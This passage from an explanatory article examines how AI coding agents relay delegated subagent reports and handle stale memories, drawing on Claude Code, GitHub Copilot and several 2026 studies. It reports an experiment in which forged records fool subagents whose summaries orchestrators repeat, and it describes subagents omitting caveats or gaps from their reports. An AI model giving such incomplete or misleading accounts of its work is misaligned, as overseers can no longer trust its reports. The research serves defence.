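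The gloss version fits the explanation less well. Haiku's summaries mentioned the warning sign even less often there, in 55 of 180 runs, yet Opus made only 20 errors. Its error rate was 13% when the summary didn't mention the sign and 7% when it did, a difference that chance could easily produce.

As Wang and Mannby point out, this evidence is correlational, because nobody randomly assigned which summaries would mention the sign. If the forgery fooled Haiku, Haiku would probably leave out the sign and also recommend the forged answer. In that case, the recommendation may have misled Opus, and restoring the missing sentence might not have helped much.

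Opus also did less work of its own when it delegated. With the stacked version, it averaged 3.2 turns with tool calls, compared with 6.3 when it read the files itself. With the gloss version, it averaged 2.5, compared with 4.7. Wang and Mannby suggest that delegation removes the occasion to check, because an orchestrator that receives a finished answer may see no reason to search the folder, where it could compare the forgery with the genuine record.

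Wang and Mannby call this a hypothesis, since delegation changes both the number of turns and the information the orchestrator receives. Another difficulty is that Opus had no file tools in the delegated Claude Code runs, so, unlike an ordinary orchestrator, it could not have opened the original records to check a suspicious summary. They propose a better test, which would keep the delegation and either require or forbid one look at the original record, but they have not run it.

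The attack did not transfer to a code repository. Wang and Mannby attribute this to how easy it is to check claims there, since a single search can settle the matter. That agrees with their hypothesis, but they give no counts for this test. But coding agents also read text that a search of the code can't confirm, such as a customer's description of a fault or a team's reasons for choosing a library. The issue tracker, where delegation led to errors in 8 of 20 runs, is closer to such text.

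The way a report arrives also affects whether a model accepts it. In the researchers' tests, models accepted the same false report in 102 of 120 runs (85%) when it came as a subagent's result and in 18 of 39 (46%) when it came as a message from another agent. Claude Code puts a header above a subagent's report warning that instructions or approvals in it carry no authority from the user. This helps against instructions in a report, but it doesn't address false statements about a file, which don't depend on the user's authority.

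### Supplying the source or warning the agent

In a further, simulated experiment, an attacker tried to mislead a worker agent, which then wrote a report for an "aggregator", an agent that answers from the reports of others. Five models were each tested as the aggregator. They made no errors in 780 trials with an honest worker. When the attacker had fooled the worker, the aggregators repeated the worker's error in 751 of 757 trials.

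The aggregators had little chance of doing better, because the workers' reports were their only evidence. Once the researchers also gave them the source, they made no errors in 780 trials, even though the workers were wrong just as often. Strong models can evidently overrule a bad report if they have the right record. In these trials the researchers supplied that record, but in practice an agent has to find it and recognise it as genuine.

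Wang and Mannby also tested remedies in a real harness, with 40 runs for each.

| Remedy | Errors in 40 runs |
|---|---|
| None | 15 |
| A verifier requires the subagent to quote the original record | 3 |
| A verifier knows only that the files may be unreliable | 1 |
| The orchestrator has instructions to read the record itself | 0 |

Wang and Mannby conclude that suspicion alone is enough, because the warning did at least as well as the quotation. The results do show that a warning helped in this setting, but quotations may still add something, since the difference between one error with the warning and three with the quotation is well within chance at this sample size. The true error rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 20% with a quotation, and from close to zero to 13% with a warning. Both remedies may also work in the same way, by making an agent go back and compare the records.

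This test could not reveal some weaknesses of a warning. The folder did contain a forgery, so the warning was always justified. Wang and Mannby don't report how often a warned agent rejected a genuine record, so the false alarm rate is unknown. They also did not try the warning on the forgery without warning signs, and a warning helps only if a suspicious reader can find something wrong. Many false claims in ordinary coding reports come from an agent's own inference, as with the discarded SQL, and a warning about unreliable files would not address those.

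When a subagent quotes its evidence, the orchestrator or a later reader can compare the quotation with the file. But the quotation can come from the wrong record. In simulated tests across 18 models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 accepted a forged document 100% of the time but never gave in to another agent's unsupported assertion. A quotation should therefore include its location, so that the orchestrator can open the file and see what the subagent left out.

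### What K2-Horizon tells the parent agent

Some developers now write this kind of check into the orchestrator's instructions. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on a family of open language models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes how the K2 team collected training examples of delegation by running another model, Kimi K3, on 908 coding tasks. The orchestrator could send a question about the repository to an "investigator" or a limited change to an "implementer", each of which started with a fresh context and returned a report. The team prompted the orchestrator to verify a report's "load-bearing details", meaning those its decision depended on, before relying on them.

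Checking only the claims that the parent agent's next action depends on takes less work than checking everything. If a subagent describes ten files and the parent intends to delete a function in one of them, the parent needs to check that function's callers but can leave the other descriptions unchecked.

The K2 team tested the finished work from each task, and 618 of the 908 parent sessions they kept as training data passed. In describing the delegation experiment, they do not give how often the parent checked a report, how many errors it found, or how the same model performed without the instruction. So the 618 successes are not evidence that the instruction works.

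The labels on the subagents' sessions can't fill this gap, because each of the 2,133 sessions the team kept took its label from the parent's session. A subagent that sent a false report is therefore labelled "correct" if the parent noticed the error and finished the task properly, and an accurate subagent doesn't get that label if the parent later broke something else.

Other harnesses give the orchestrator different instructions. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) quotes a prompt that tells the orchestrator not to redo delegated tasks and to "quickly review" the changes a subagent returns. This review can catch a bad edit, but it may miss a wrong statement about code that the subagent only read. The two instructions are compatible, because an orchestrator can read the one line its decision depends on without repeating the whole investigation.

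Sometimes the decision depends on a judgment rather than a fact. In *Singularity-Bench* (2026), agents build servers for running language models, and in one experiment the researchers required GPT-6.1 Sol to use subagents. One subagent reviewed a possible redesign and described it as "a new execution/cache/loader stack, not a safe flag change". The main agent followed this advice and kept the existing design, and the server earned little per GPU-hour. The description may have been accurate, but the main agent also needed an estimate of the gain, preferably from a small test, to decide whether the redesign was worthwhile.

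### What a checkable report contains

The orchestrator can check a claim about code with less work if the subagent reports the file, the line, a short quotation and the commit, since line numbers change between commits. The harness can then confirm automatically that the quoted text is there. The orchestrator still has to judge whether the text supports the claim, but it can start from the quoted passage.

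A subagent's report on a search or test should include the exact command and the relevant output. *Verify what the agent did, not what it said it did*, an online guide for Claude Code users, gives an example of why a total is not enough. A subagent reports 17 places where the code calls `legacyAuthorize`, but a search returns 23 lines. The guide concludes that the subagent missed six calls, probably because some use a capital L and its search was case-sensitive.

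But the guide's own search is also case-sensitive, so it would have missed those calls. It also counts every line that contains the name, including comments, imports and the function's definition, so the two numbers could differ even if the subagent had found every call. With the subagent's command and its list of 17 locations, the orchestrator could see which lines only one of the searches had found.

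A subagent should also report what it did not check. *I told a sub-agent to check before committing. Minutes later, I didn't* describes a change meant to stop users of one workspace from reading another's data. The agent reported that 911 tests had passed, 29 had been skipped and none had failed. The developer had already authorised an automatic merge if the tests passed.

The skipped tests all needed a live database, and one of them was the only test of the new protection. The agent had also written that it had not yet verified the change against a live database, and it gave the command for doing so. When the test of the protection ran, it failed because the account running the queries had administrator rights that bypass the protection. This is one developer's report, but it shows how a summary such as "all tests pass" could easily drop the agent's caveat, which was the only reason to wait.

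Further summaries also have to preserve such details. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace agents' evidence, recommends recording which agent introduced a claim, which one verified or reused it, and which message carried it. In a chain of subagents, this record would show whether two agents had checked a finding separately or the second had only repeated it.

*Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) turns this into an automatic test. At each hand-over, the test checks that the response contains the claim in a valid format, that the agent has kept the claim's support status, source and evidence, and that the record of previous hand-overs is correct. The claim has complete provenance only if it passes all five checks. The test would catch an agent that changed "unverified" to "verified" or dropped the source, but not a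 claim that was wrong from the start, because it compares each output with what the agent received without reassessing the evidence.

The orchestrator can ask for these details when it delegates. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) advises that every brief specify the return format, the success criteria, and when the subagent should stop and report uncertainty. For the date function, the orchestrator could ask for every caller with its file and line, the search command, and any places the search didn't cover.

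A longer report uses up some of the context that delegation was meant to save. File references and short quotations take little space, and the full output can stay in the transcript. In Claude Code, the orchestrator can also resume a finished subagent to ask for a missing detail, because the subagent still has its earlier tool calls and results. The built-in Explore subagent may finish without returning the identifier needed to resume it, so its first report should include the evidence that matters.

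In the invented case, a checkable report might have read: "Removed `parse_legacy_date` after replacing its call in `import_orders.py`. I relied on a memory from early March that listed no other caller and did not search the current code. The test suite exited with code 0 after the last edit." The orchestrator would then have known to search the current code for other callers.

A subagent that overlooks a gap in its work may leave that gap out of its report, as many agents did in the file-review experiment described above. The harness can attach its own list of the commands the subagent ran. For the clean-up job, that list would have contained no search for callers.

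## How Claude Code and GitHub Copilot handle memories that may be out of date

The clean-up subagent in the invented case skipped the search for callers because it already had a note with the answer. Claude Code and GitHub Copilot, GitHub's family of coding agents, both try to make an agent check such a note against the code before relying on it. Claude Code attaches a warning to memories more than about two days old. Copilot stores each fact about a repository with the code locations that support it, and instructs the agent to reread those locations before using the fact. It also deletes facts that go unused for 28 days.

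### What Anthropic has published

Anthropic's own pages describe only part of Claude Code's design. According to Anthropic's *Changelog*, version 2.1.75 added last-modified timestamps to memory files to help the model judge which memories are "fresh vs. stale". The timestamp, in a field called `modified` at the top of the file, shows only when the model last wrote the file, although Anthropic describes it in the documentation as showing the user and the model how current the fact is.

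The Claude Code documentation does not mention any warning about a memory's age. It does say that Claude Code loads the `MEMORY.md` index only up to a limit at the start of a session, and that the harness measures the file each time the model writes to it. If the index is close to the limit, the harness reminds the model to shorten it by moving details to other files and by merging or dropping stale entries. If the index is over the limit, the harness still saves it but returns an error with an instruction to rewrite it, because the next session will not load anything past the limit.

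This reminder depends on the size of the index, so a short index never triggers it, even if it is full of false notes. Anthropic also doesn't mention checking entries against the code at that point. A model trimming the index may drop a true entry because it looks old and keep a false one because it looks useful. The model can also still open the separate file for an entry past the limit.

Claude Code's `/doctor prompt-audit` command looks for outdated instructions, including references to files or commands that don't exist. It proposes edits and makes them only if the user agrees. By default, it checks instruction files such as `CLAUDE.md` but not auto memory, although a user can point it at another file or directory.

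### What the source code adds

*记忆新鲜度* ("Memory Freshness"), an unofficial Chinese guide to the program's source code, prints the function that produces the age warning. The warning gives the memory's age in days and describes memories as "point-in-time observations, not live state". It adds that claims about code behavior and references to specific lines may be outdated, and includes an instruction for the model to verify them against the current code before stating them as fact.

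According to the guide, the harness adds this warning when it attaches a memory that seems relevant to the conversation and when the model opens a memory file itself. The function rounds the time since the file's last modification down to whole days and returns a warning only if the result is greater than one. A memory saved on Monday at noon therefore carries no warning until Wednesday at noon.

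Other outside accounts describe this threshold less precisely. *Deep Dive into Claude Code Harness* puts it at more than one day, which is correct only if age is counted in whole days. *Temporal Freshness & Verification*, a tutorial that the tool Code IQ generated from the source, gives one day in some places and 48 hours in another. Ratiba, a user guide, quotes the same warning but calls the threshold configurable, although the printed function contains a fixed number.

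According to a comment in the source code, the warning states an age instead of a date because models are poor at date arithmetic, and a raw timestamp doesn't prompt them to check for staleness the way "47 days ago" does. The guide cites no measurements for this. If the comment is right, the `modified` field has limited value without the warning, because it contains a raw timestamp.

The source also contains instructions that apply to memories of any age. *Temporal Freshness & Verification* reproduces a passage that treats the mention of a function or file as a claim that it existed when the model wrote the memory. The model should check that a named file exists and search for a named function. *记忆新鲜度* reproduces another instruction, which is to trust the current code if it conflicts with a memory, and then to update or remove the memory.

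*Deep Dive into Claude Code Harness* describes a separate model, Claude Sonnet, that selects up to five relevant memories for the main model, seeing only their file names, descriptions and timestamps. The list it selects from covers at most the 200 most recently modified files, so in a large directory Sonnet can't select the oldest files even if they are still accurate. The main model can still open them itself.

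The accounts that print the function agree on it, and Ratiba quotes the same text, so there is good evidence for how the warning worked in the version they describe. It is less certain that the warning still works this way. Anthropic says in *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) that it removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. It does not say whether it cut the memory instructions. Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code*, an independent release tracker, lists changes to memory guidance or behaviour in several releases from July and August.

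Claude Code may also have changed how it cleans up old memories. *记忆新鲜度* found no code that automatically deletes them. But Piebald's *Claude Code System Prompts*, a collection extracted from version 2.1.186 (June 2026), includes a prompt for an agent that deletes stale or invalidated memory files and merges duplicates. The collection doesn't show when this agent runs or how it decides that a memory is stale.

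### Where the age warning falls short

The warning works only if the model acts on it. Anthropic recommends using a hook, a command that the harness runs at a fixed point, to block an action regardless of what the model decides. No account of the source describes a hook that makes the model check a memory. A model can read the warning, skip the search and repeat the old claim without the harness stopping it.

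A general warning helped in Wang and Mannby's test, where the folder always contained a forgery, but most memories in a real project may well be true. Every memory at least two days old carries the warning, whether or not anything has changed, so the warning does little to help the model choose which memories to check. Neither Anthropic nor the outside accounts give figures for how often the model checks a memory after seeing the warning.

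Another weakness is that the program calculates age from the file's modification date, so any edit makes every claim in the file look new. Suppose a file contains a caller count and a note about the test database, both written on the same day in March. If the model corrects the database note in late April, the warning disappears for two days, although nobody has checked the caller count for seven weeks. *记忆新鲜度* mentions that a user can bring an old file back into the 200 newest by updating its date without changing its contents.

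Moving files between machines can have the same effect. Git does not store modification times, so files in a fresh clone normally get the time at which Git wrote them. If a team keeps a subagent's memories under version control, a note from March would look new after a colleague clones the repository in April. This assumes the harness dates subagent memories in the same way, which the outside accounts don't establish. The clone would keep the `modified` field because it is part of the file's text, but the printed function uses the date from the file system.

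Age is also a rough guide to how likely a claim is to be false. Ratiba distinguishes stable claims, which may hold for years, from volatile ones, which the next commit can make false. A team's choice of Temporal for workflow orchestration is stable, while the number of database models in the codebase is volatile. A count of callers is also volatile, and may be wrong within minutes when several subagents edit a repository in parallel. Under the two-day threshold, both kinds of claim have no warning at first and later get the same one.

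The outside accounts describe the warning only for individual memory files, not for the index. The index collects lines that the model wrote at different times, so a single modification date couldn't give the age of each line. If an index line contains the whole claim, for example that `parse_legacy_date` has only one caller, the model may not open the file behind it, in which case it won't see that file's warning.

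### How Copilot stores and checks a fact

*Building an agentic memory system for GitHub Copilot*, an engineering post by Tiferet Gazit of GitHub, explains why the company chose a different design, in which agents check a memory when they use it. GitHub considered a background service that would remove duplicates, resolve conflicts, track branches and delete stale entries. It judged this too complex and too expensive in model calls at its scale, and agents would still have had to reconcile the memories with any later changes when they used them. GitHub also reasoned that a stored fact is hard to find but easy to verify.

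The process has four steps:

1. While working on a task, an agent notices something that is likely to matter in later tasks and calls a tool to store it. The entry contains a subject, the fact, citations to particular files and lines, and the reason for keeping it.
2. When a later session starts, Copilot loads the repository's most recent memories into the agent's prompt.
3. Before applying a memory, the agent is supposed to open the cited locations on the current branch and check that the memory is accurate and relevant.
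4. If the code contradicts the memory, or a cited location doesn't exist, the prompt encourages the agent to store a corrected version. If the memory is accurate and useful, the prompt encourages the agent to store it again, which refreshes its timestamp.

GitHub says these few reads added no significant delay in its testing. Because the agent checks the branch it is working on, the design can also handle facts from pull requests that never merged. For example, Copilot may store a logging convention from an abandoned branch, but an agent on the main branch should find that the code there does not follow it. Claude Code's age warning does not depend on the branch.

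GitHub's documentation, last available in a version from June 2026, states that "Only validated facts are used." The engineering post describes a weaker safeguard, in which the agent already has the memories in its prompt when the session starts and is instructed to check them. GitHub does not describe any program that withholds a fact until the agent has opened the citations. So Copilot, like Claude Code, relies on a model to follow instructions. A memory could also influence an agent's plan without the agent deciding to "apply" it, for instance by steering it towards one directory rather than another.

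Copilot's instruction is easier to follow because the agent knows which lines to open. It also applies to every memory the agent wants to use, however recent.

Copilot doesn't check personal preferences the same way, because the code can't show whether a user who once asked for short functions still wants them. It may store a quotation from the user as the citation, and it later uses its "best judgment" to decide whether the preference still holds.

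When Copilot's code review stores a fact about a repository, that fact can later guide Copilot's coding agent or command-line tool, and it is available to everyone who uses Copilot Memory in that repository. Sharing is useful when the fact is right, but it spreads mistakes just as easily. Only actions by users with write access can create these facts. Copilot Memory was opt-in at first. GitHub's *Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users* (2026) announced in March that it was on by default for those individual subscribers.

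GitHub's *Copilot Memory has more controls for deletion, scope, and the Copilot CLI* (2026) describes further changes in May. The permission prompt for storing a memory now shows whether the entry will be visible to all the repository's contributors or only to the user. Administrators can also turn the feature off for a repository, which stops Copilot from storing or reading facts there. This doesn't delete existing facts, so an owner who suspects they are wrong has to delete them separately.

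### How long Copilot keeps a fact

When GitHub (2026) announced the public preview in January, it said that memories expire after 28 days. According to the June documentation, Copilot deletes a fact or preference after 28 days without use, and the period may start again whenever Copilot successfully validates and uses the entry. This may clarify the original rule rather than change it, since the engineering post already describes agents storing useful memories again to refresh their timestamps.

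This rule would have helped in the invented case. The note about `parse_legacy_date` dates from early March, so Copilot would have deleted it by late April unless an agent had used it in between. The clean-up subagent would then have had no caller count to rely on and would have had to search for callers.

The same rule also removes true facts that agents rarely need. If somebody edits a repository's export script once a year, a warning about its odd date format will be gone long before the next edit. A fact that agents use every week can stay indefinitely, which is good if their checks are sound. But if an agent wrongly validates a false fact, the period before removal may start again, and if the agent also stores the fact again, it moves up among the recent memories that Copilot loads first.

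### What GitHub tested

GitHub's own tests are the main evidence for this design. In one, the company planted false memories in repositories. Each contradicted the code and cited either irrelevant lines or locations that did not exist. GitHub reports that agents checked the citations in every test case, found the contradictions and stored corrected versions.

It does not say how many memories it planted, in how many repositories, or which models it used. Without the number of cases, a perfect result is hard to interpret, because ten successes out of ten would be compatible with a failure rate of about one in four. The planted memories were also fairly easy to recognise, since an agent that opened the citation would find nothing relevant there. A harder test would cite a real line that seems to support a false claim. Catching memories with broken citations doesn't show that Copilot would catch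 a well-made false memory, like the forgeries without warning signs in Wang and Mannby's experiments.

GitHub also doesn't report how often agents rejected true memories. An agent that discarded every memory with an imperfect citation would do well on this test but lose useful information in ordinary work.

In a second test, GitHub measured code review with a realistic set of memories. It first ran agents on older tasks and let them store what they found, with extra memories from branches abandoned or closed without merging. It then ran code review on a separate set of pull requests. With memories, precision rose by 3% and recall by 4%. The post gives no starting values, so it isn't clear whether these are percentage points or relative increases.

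The company then ran A/B tests, in which some developers' agents had access to memories and others' did not.

| Copilot agent | Measure | Without memories | With memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | Pull requests merged | 83% | 90% |
| Code review | Positive feedback on comments | 75% | 77% |

The share of the coding agent's pull requests that developers did not merge fell from 17% to 10%, which is a substantial difference. The difference for code review was small. GitHub gives a p-value below 0.00001 for both, so chance alone would very rarely produce differences this large.

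GitHub does not publish the sample sizes, but the p-values allow a rough estimate. With two equal groups and independent observations, a seven-point gap would need around 900 pull requests per group to reach the reported p-value. A two-point gap would need around 18,000 comments per group, though rounding in the published percentages makes this figure very uncertain. Pull requests from the same repository are not fully independent, and GitHub doesn't say whether its calculation allowed for this or how it assigned developers to the groups.

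The results support the claim that Copilot works better with this memory system than without one. They do not show how much the citation check contributes, because GitHub does not report results for a group that had memories but was not told to verify them. If most stored facts were still true during the test, such a group might have done almost as well. A merged pull request is also only indirect evidence that the agent's memories were correct, since a developer may merge a change and discover its faults later.

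### One renamed file in both products

GitHub illustrates its design with an API version number that has to be the same in three files. A simpler example with two files shows how both products handle a change. The client defines `API_VERSION` on line 12 of `src/client/sdk/constants.ts`, and the server defines `APIVersion` on line 8 of `server/routes/api.go`. An agent stores a memory that the two must match. This rule isn't written in either file, so Claude Code's model might reasonably keep it as something it can't derive from the code.

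Three weeks later, a developer renames `constants.ts` to `version.ts` and asks an agent to raise the server's version number. If the agents follow their instructions, Claude Code and GitHub Copilot handle the request as follows.

| Step | Claude Code | GitHub Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Storing the memory | The model writes a memory file that names both source files, and the harness adds the time. | The agent stores the rule with citations to both lines and a reason. |
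| Loading it | The index loads at the start, and the memory file follows if it seems relevant. | The memory loads at the start if it is among the most recent. |
| Reason to check | The memory carries a warning that it is 21 days old, and the general instructions apply. | The agent has to check the citations before using the memory. |
| Result of the check | `constants.ts` does not exist. | The server citation is valid, but the client citation leads nowhere. |
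| Repair | The model finds `API_VERSION` in `version.ts` and edits the memory file. | The agent finds `API_VERSION` in `version.ts` and stores a corrected memory. |

In both products, the agent has to recognise that the missing file doesn't make the rule false. The client and server versions must still match, and only the location of one has changed. If the agent discards the memory as outdated, it will change only the server's version number and cause the mismatch the memory was meant to prevent.

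GitHub's instruction to store a corrected version seems broadly right. GitHub says Copilot uses only validated facts, but doesn't explain what happens to a fact with one valid citation and one broken one. It also doesn't say whether a corrected memory immediately replaces the old one. If both remain, a later session could load them together.

The two designs differ more if the developer renames the file only an hour after the agent stores the memory. The rename immediately breaks Copilot's citation, and the next agent that checks it will notice. Claude Code will not show its age warning for two days, and until then the only protection is the general instruction to confirm that a named file exists. Several agents working on a project at once are likely to make many changes in that time.

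Correcting an outdated memory in Claude Code gives the whole memory file a new modification date, so any other claims in the file also look newer. Copilot stores the corrected memory as a separate entry with its own citations, so the correction doesn't make unrelated facts look newer.

### When the cited code has not changed

A citation check can miss a false memory if the cited line stays the same but the code that uses it changes. Suppose a server sends the value of `APIVersion` with every response. A developer then puts the version number in a settings file, `config/api.yaml`, and changes the server to read it from there. The old constant remains on line 8 of `api.go` because an internal status page still displays it.

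An agent that has to raise the version from v2.1.4 to v2.2.0 opens both lines cited in the memory and finds matching version numbers. It changes both and reports that the client and server versions are in sync. But the server still sends v2.1.4 because it now takes its version from `config/api.yaml`. The memory was true when the agent stored it, and its citations still point to the right lines, but matching those two numbers no longer keeps the client and server in sync.

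The check can then make the problem last longer. The citations look valid and the memory seemed useful, so the agent may store it again, which extends its life. Storing a hash of line 8 to detect changes would not help either, because the line's text is the same.

An agent following Claude Code's instructions won't reliably catch this case, because the file exists and a search for `APIVersion` finds the constant. The search results would also show that only the status page still uses the constant, which the agent couldn't learn from line 8 alone. An agent that read those results carefully could work out that the server gets its version from somewhere else. A Copilot agent could run the same search, but the citation check doesn't require it.

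The caller count in the invented case has a related problem. A Copilot-style memory that `parse_legacy_date` has only one caller would cite the line in `import_orders.py` that calls it. When the clean-up agent checks that citation in late April, the call is still there, so the memory appears to be correct. The citation can't mention the new call because it is in `refund_report.py`, which didn't exist when the agent stored the memory.

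Here, Claude Code's instruction to search for a named function would work better, because the search would return calls in both files and show that the count is wrong. A citation can support a claim that something exists in a particular place, but a claim that nothing else exists requires a search of the whole codebase.

An agent could store that search with the memory. For the caller count, it would record the command that found the callers and the commit it ran on, and a later agent would rerun the command instead of rereading one line. For the version numbers, a developer could write a test that starts the server and checks that the version it sends matches the one the client expects. This test would fail in the `config/api.yaml` case even if no agent remembered the rule.

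## Detecting memories that a later change has made false

Claude Code's age warning does not depend on whether the code has changed, and Copilot's citation check leaves the judgement to the agent that rereads the lines. Three research systems from 2026 are designed to identify memories that a particular change has made false. EA-Graph compares the current code with the code an agent checked when storing the memory. CUPMEM compares each new statement with older beliefs. PACMI follows recorded links from a false memory to the conclusions based on it.

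### Anchoring a memory to code

A missing file is fairly easy to detect. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) used a script to extract every path named in repositories' instruction files and flag those that had once existed but no longer did. Two coding agents then checked whether the instructions still presented each flagged path as current.

*EA-Graph* (Hsu, Chi and Everett, 2026) deals with changes that leave every path intact. For example, an agent verifies that a function behaves correctly and records the result. Later, somebody changes one value in a table that the function reads. The project still compiles, but the recorded result is now false.

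EA-Graph ties a memory to the pieces of code and data that the agent relied on, called its anchors. For each anchor it stores a content hash, a short fingerprint of the text that changes when the text does. To check the memory, the program recomputes the hashes from the current code. If one differs, EA-Graph withdraws the memory and names the anchor that changed, instead of passing the old claim to the model with a caveat.

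In the researchers' example, a table in `rates.py` holds two rates, 0.10 for "base" and 0.80 for "vip", and an agent has verified the price calculation for each. The rest of the code refers to the rates by other names, so EA-Graph follows each name back to its table entry and hashes the two entries separately. The supplier then sends a new version of the file that leaves the base entry unchanged but omits the new vip entry. The base memory remains valid, and EA-Graph marks the vip memory "unprovable" because its support has changed and nobody can see the replacement. The agent should keep 0.80 in the code for now, since losing the proof doesn't show that the rate is wrong. If the new entry had arrived with a different rate, the memory would count as "affected" and the agent could check it again.

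### Files, functions and single values

EA-Graph anchors a memory to a function's logic and, separately, to each value the function reads. If it hashed the whole of `rates.py` instead, a change to the vip rate would also withdraw the base memory, which is a false alarm. If it hashed only the text of the pricing function, it would miss the change, because the function reads the rate from the table and its own text stays the same.

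Hsu and colleagues measured the false alarms in seven generated codebases with 96 behaviours each. After an update, a file-level check flagged 81 to 91 of the behaviours, but only 14 to 18 were affected or unprovable, so about four in five alarms were false. They compared checking by file with checking by single values and pieces of logic, but did not test checking by whole functions. *MemTrace* (2026) reports that, in other coding tasks, at least one linked file later changed for 57.0% of 9,226 memories tied to files. A file-level check would have flagged all of these memories, but the paper does not show how many became false.

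Hashing even a small unit of code can cause false alarms, since reformatting a line changes the hash without changing what the code does. EA-Graph's alarms matched the right answers exactly, so the generated codebases apparently contained no such edits.

Small units also need a complete list of anchors. If the list omits a value that the function reads, a change to that value goes undetected and the stale memory appears current. Hsu and colleagues suggest building one list from the source code and another from the record of what the agent consulted, then comparing them. In the `config/api.yaml` case, the memory would be flagged only if the anchors included the server code that sends the version number.

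### Knowing that a memory is stale and repairing the code

In the main experiment, each codebase had a Python reference, which the agent could read but not run, and a TypeScript translation that had passed verification. The researchers then replaced the reference with a new version in which about eighteen values had changed, two steps of one behaviour were swapped, and three definitions were missing. The agent had to update the translation and classify all 96 behaviours as unaffected, affected or unprovable.

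Some agents had the EA-Graph store, others had prose notes recording that each behaviour had passed a check and where, and a third group had no record. Both kinds of record were complete and correct before the update. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 each ran once per codebase in each condition, for 42 sessions. F1 here measures how well the agent found the affected and unprovable behaviours, and the repair rate is the share of repairable hidden-test failures that the agent fixed.

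| Model | Memory | Median F1 | Lowest F1 | Median repair rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | EA-Graph | 1.000 | 0.364 | 10.0% |
| Haiku 4.5 | Prose notes | 0.270 | 0.000 | 0.0% |
| Haiku 4.5 | None | 0.286 | 0.000 | 0.0% |
| Sonnet 5 | EA-Graph | 1.000 | 1.000 | 84.6% |
| Sonnet 5 | Prose notes | 0.971 | 0.718 | 76.9% |
| Sonnet 5 | None | 1.000 | 0.694 | 80.4% |

With Haiku, EA-Graph beat both alternatives in all seven codebases (p = 0.0156 for each comparison), and the prose notes were not detectably better than no record. With Sonnet, the differences were not significant because it often scored perfectly without EA-Graph. Sonnet worked out what had changed by comparing the new reference with the translation, which still contained the old values. Haiku could have done the same, but only one of its 14 sessions without EA-Graph scored high that way.

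The perfect scores reflect the store more than the agents. In 13 of the 14 EA-Graph sessions, the agent's list of doubtful behaviours matched the store's, and the store was right every time. The researchers had given the store the exact list of what each behaviour reads, so the experiment doesn't show how well the store works when anchors are missing. In the remaining session, Haiku rejected most of the correct alarms after reasoning about them and reported only 22% of the doubtful behaviours.

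The wording of the question also affected the scores. The researchers first asked which behaviours were affected by a change to "something they depend on", and some agents took this to include any change in an imported file. The median score with EA-Graph was 0.67 under that wording. It rose to 1.000 with the same store and model when the researchers told agents to judge each behaviour by the values and logic it uses. An orchestrator that delegates such a check has to be equally specific about what counts as affected.

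Most coding agents can also check version history, which the researchers removed from this test because, in an early round, 19 of 24 sessions compared the new reference with the previous commit, making the type of memory irrelevant. Their results therefore apply most directly to code that comes without version history, such as a supplier's software kit. Where Git is available, an agent could use a memory that names its anchors and a commit to look up changes made to those anchors since that commit.

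Judging by the repair rates, finding a stale memory is much easier than fixing the code. Haiku with EA-Graph identified almost all the doubtful behaviours but typically fixed only a tenth of the fixable failures. In one session it classified all 17 doubtful behaviours correctly, then regenerated the whole data file and reordered an operation. The translation had passed 520 of the 576 hidden tests before these edits and none afterwards, so the repair needs its own check.

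### Beliefs that nobody has corrected

*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) studied memories that a later remark makes false without directly contradicting them. Its benchmark covers everyday personal facts, such as where a user lives, how they commute and what they eat, and does not test memories of code. Language models wrote its 400 scenarios, and members of the research team reviewed them. Each scenario hides an older and a newer statement in about 150,000 tokens of chat history.

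In half the scenarios (Type I), both statements concern the same fact. For example, a user says they live in Seattle and later mentions setting up utilities for a new flat in Portland. In the other half (Type II), the newer statement reports a change in something else that the old belief depends on. For example, a user says they cycle to work and later mentions breaking a leg.

Each scenario comes with three kinds of query, which makes 1,200 in total:

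- A direct question asks whether the user still cycles to work.
- A false-premise query asks for a bike maintenance plan "since the user rides a bike every day".
- A practical request asks for this week's commute plan and mentions neither the bike nor the injury.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with Type I before the slash and Type II after it. LightMem and CUPMEM are memory systems, and both ran on GPT-4o-mini.

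| Model or system | Direct question | False premise | Practical request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.0 / 69.0 | 30.0 / 14.0 | 71.0 / 55.0 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.0 / 42.0 | 4.0 / 3.5 | 39.0 / 23.0 | 31.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 41.0 / 25.0 | 1.5 / 1.5 | 42.0 / 23.5 | 22.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.0 / 9.0 | 2.0 / 2.0 | 29.0 / 17.0 | 15.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 36.0 / 21.5 | 1.0 / 0.0 | 21.5 / 7.5 | 14.6 |
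| GPT-5.4 nano | 20.5 / 9.0 | 1.5 / 0.0 | 21.5 / 6.5 | 9.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 30.0 / 9.5 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 11.0 / 1.5 | 8.7 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 10.5 / 5.5 | 1.5 / 5.0 | 8.0 / 2.5 | 5.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.5 / 6.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 3.0 / 0.0 | 2.6 |
| LightMem | 52.5 / 21.5 | 1.0 / 0.5 | 23.5 / 7.5 | 17.8 |
| CUPMEM | 91.0 / 89.0 | 78.0 / 75.0 | 32.0 / 43.0 | 68.0 |

Four other memory systems scored between 5.1% and 8.3% overall. False premises in the queries caused the most trouble. Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised 92% of the outdated Type I beliefs when asked directly, but rejected them only 30% of the time when the query presupposed them.

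Newer models may do better. *TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adapted the Type II scenarios to a team of agents, and Gemini 3 Flash scored 70.3% with an ordinary static memory. Because the adaptation changed the set-up, this score doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the model.

STALE also can't measure false alarms, because every scenario contains a belief that has become false. A model that distrusted all old statements would do well on the first two kinds of query. Some of the expected inferences are debatable too. In one scenario, a user who lives in Portland later mentions that dry heat has driven a bark scorpion into their boot, and the model is expected to infer that they have moved, although they could be travelling.

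### CUPMEM's check when new information arrives

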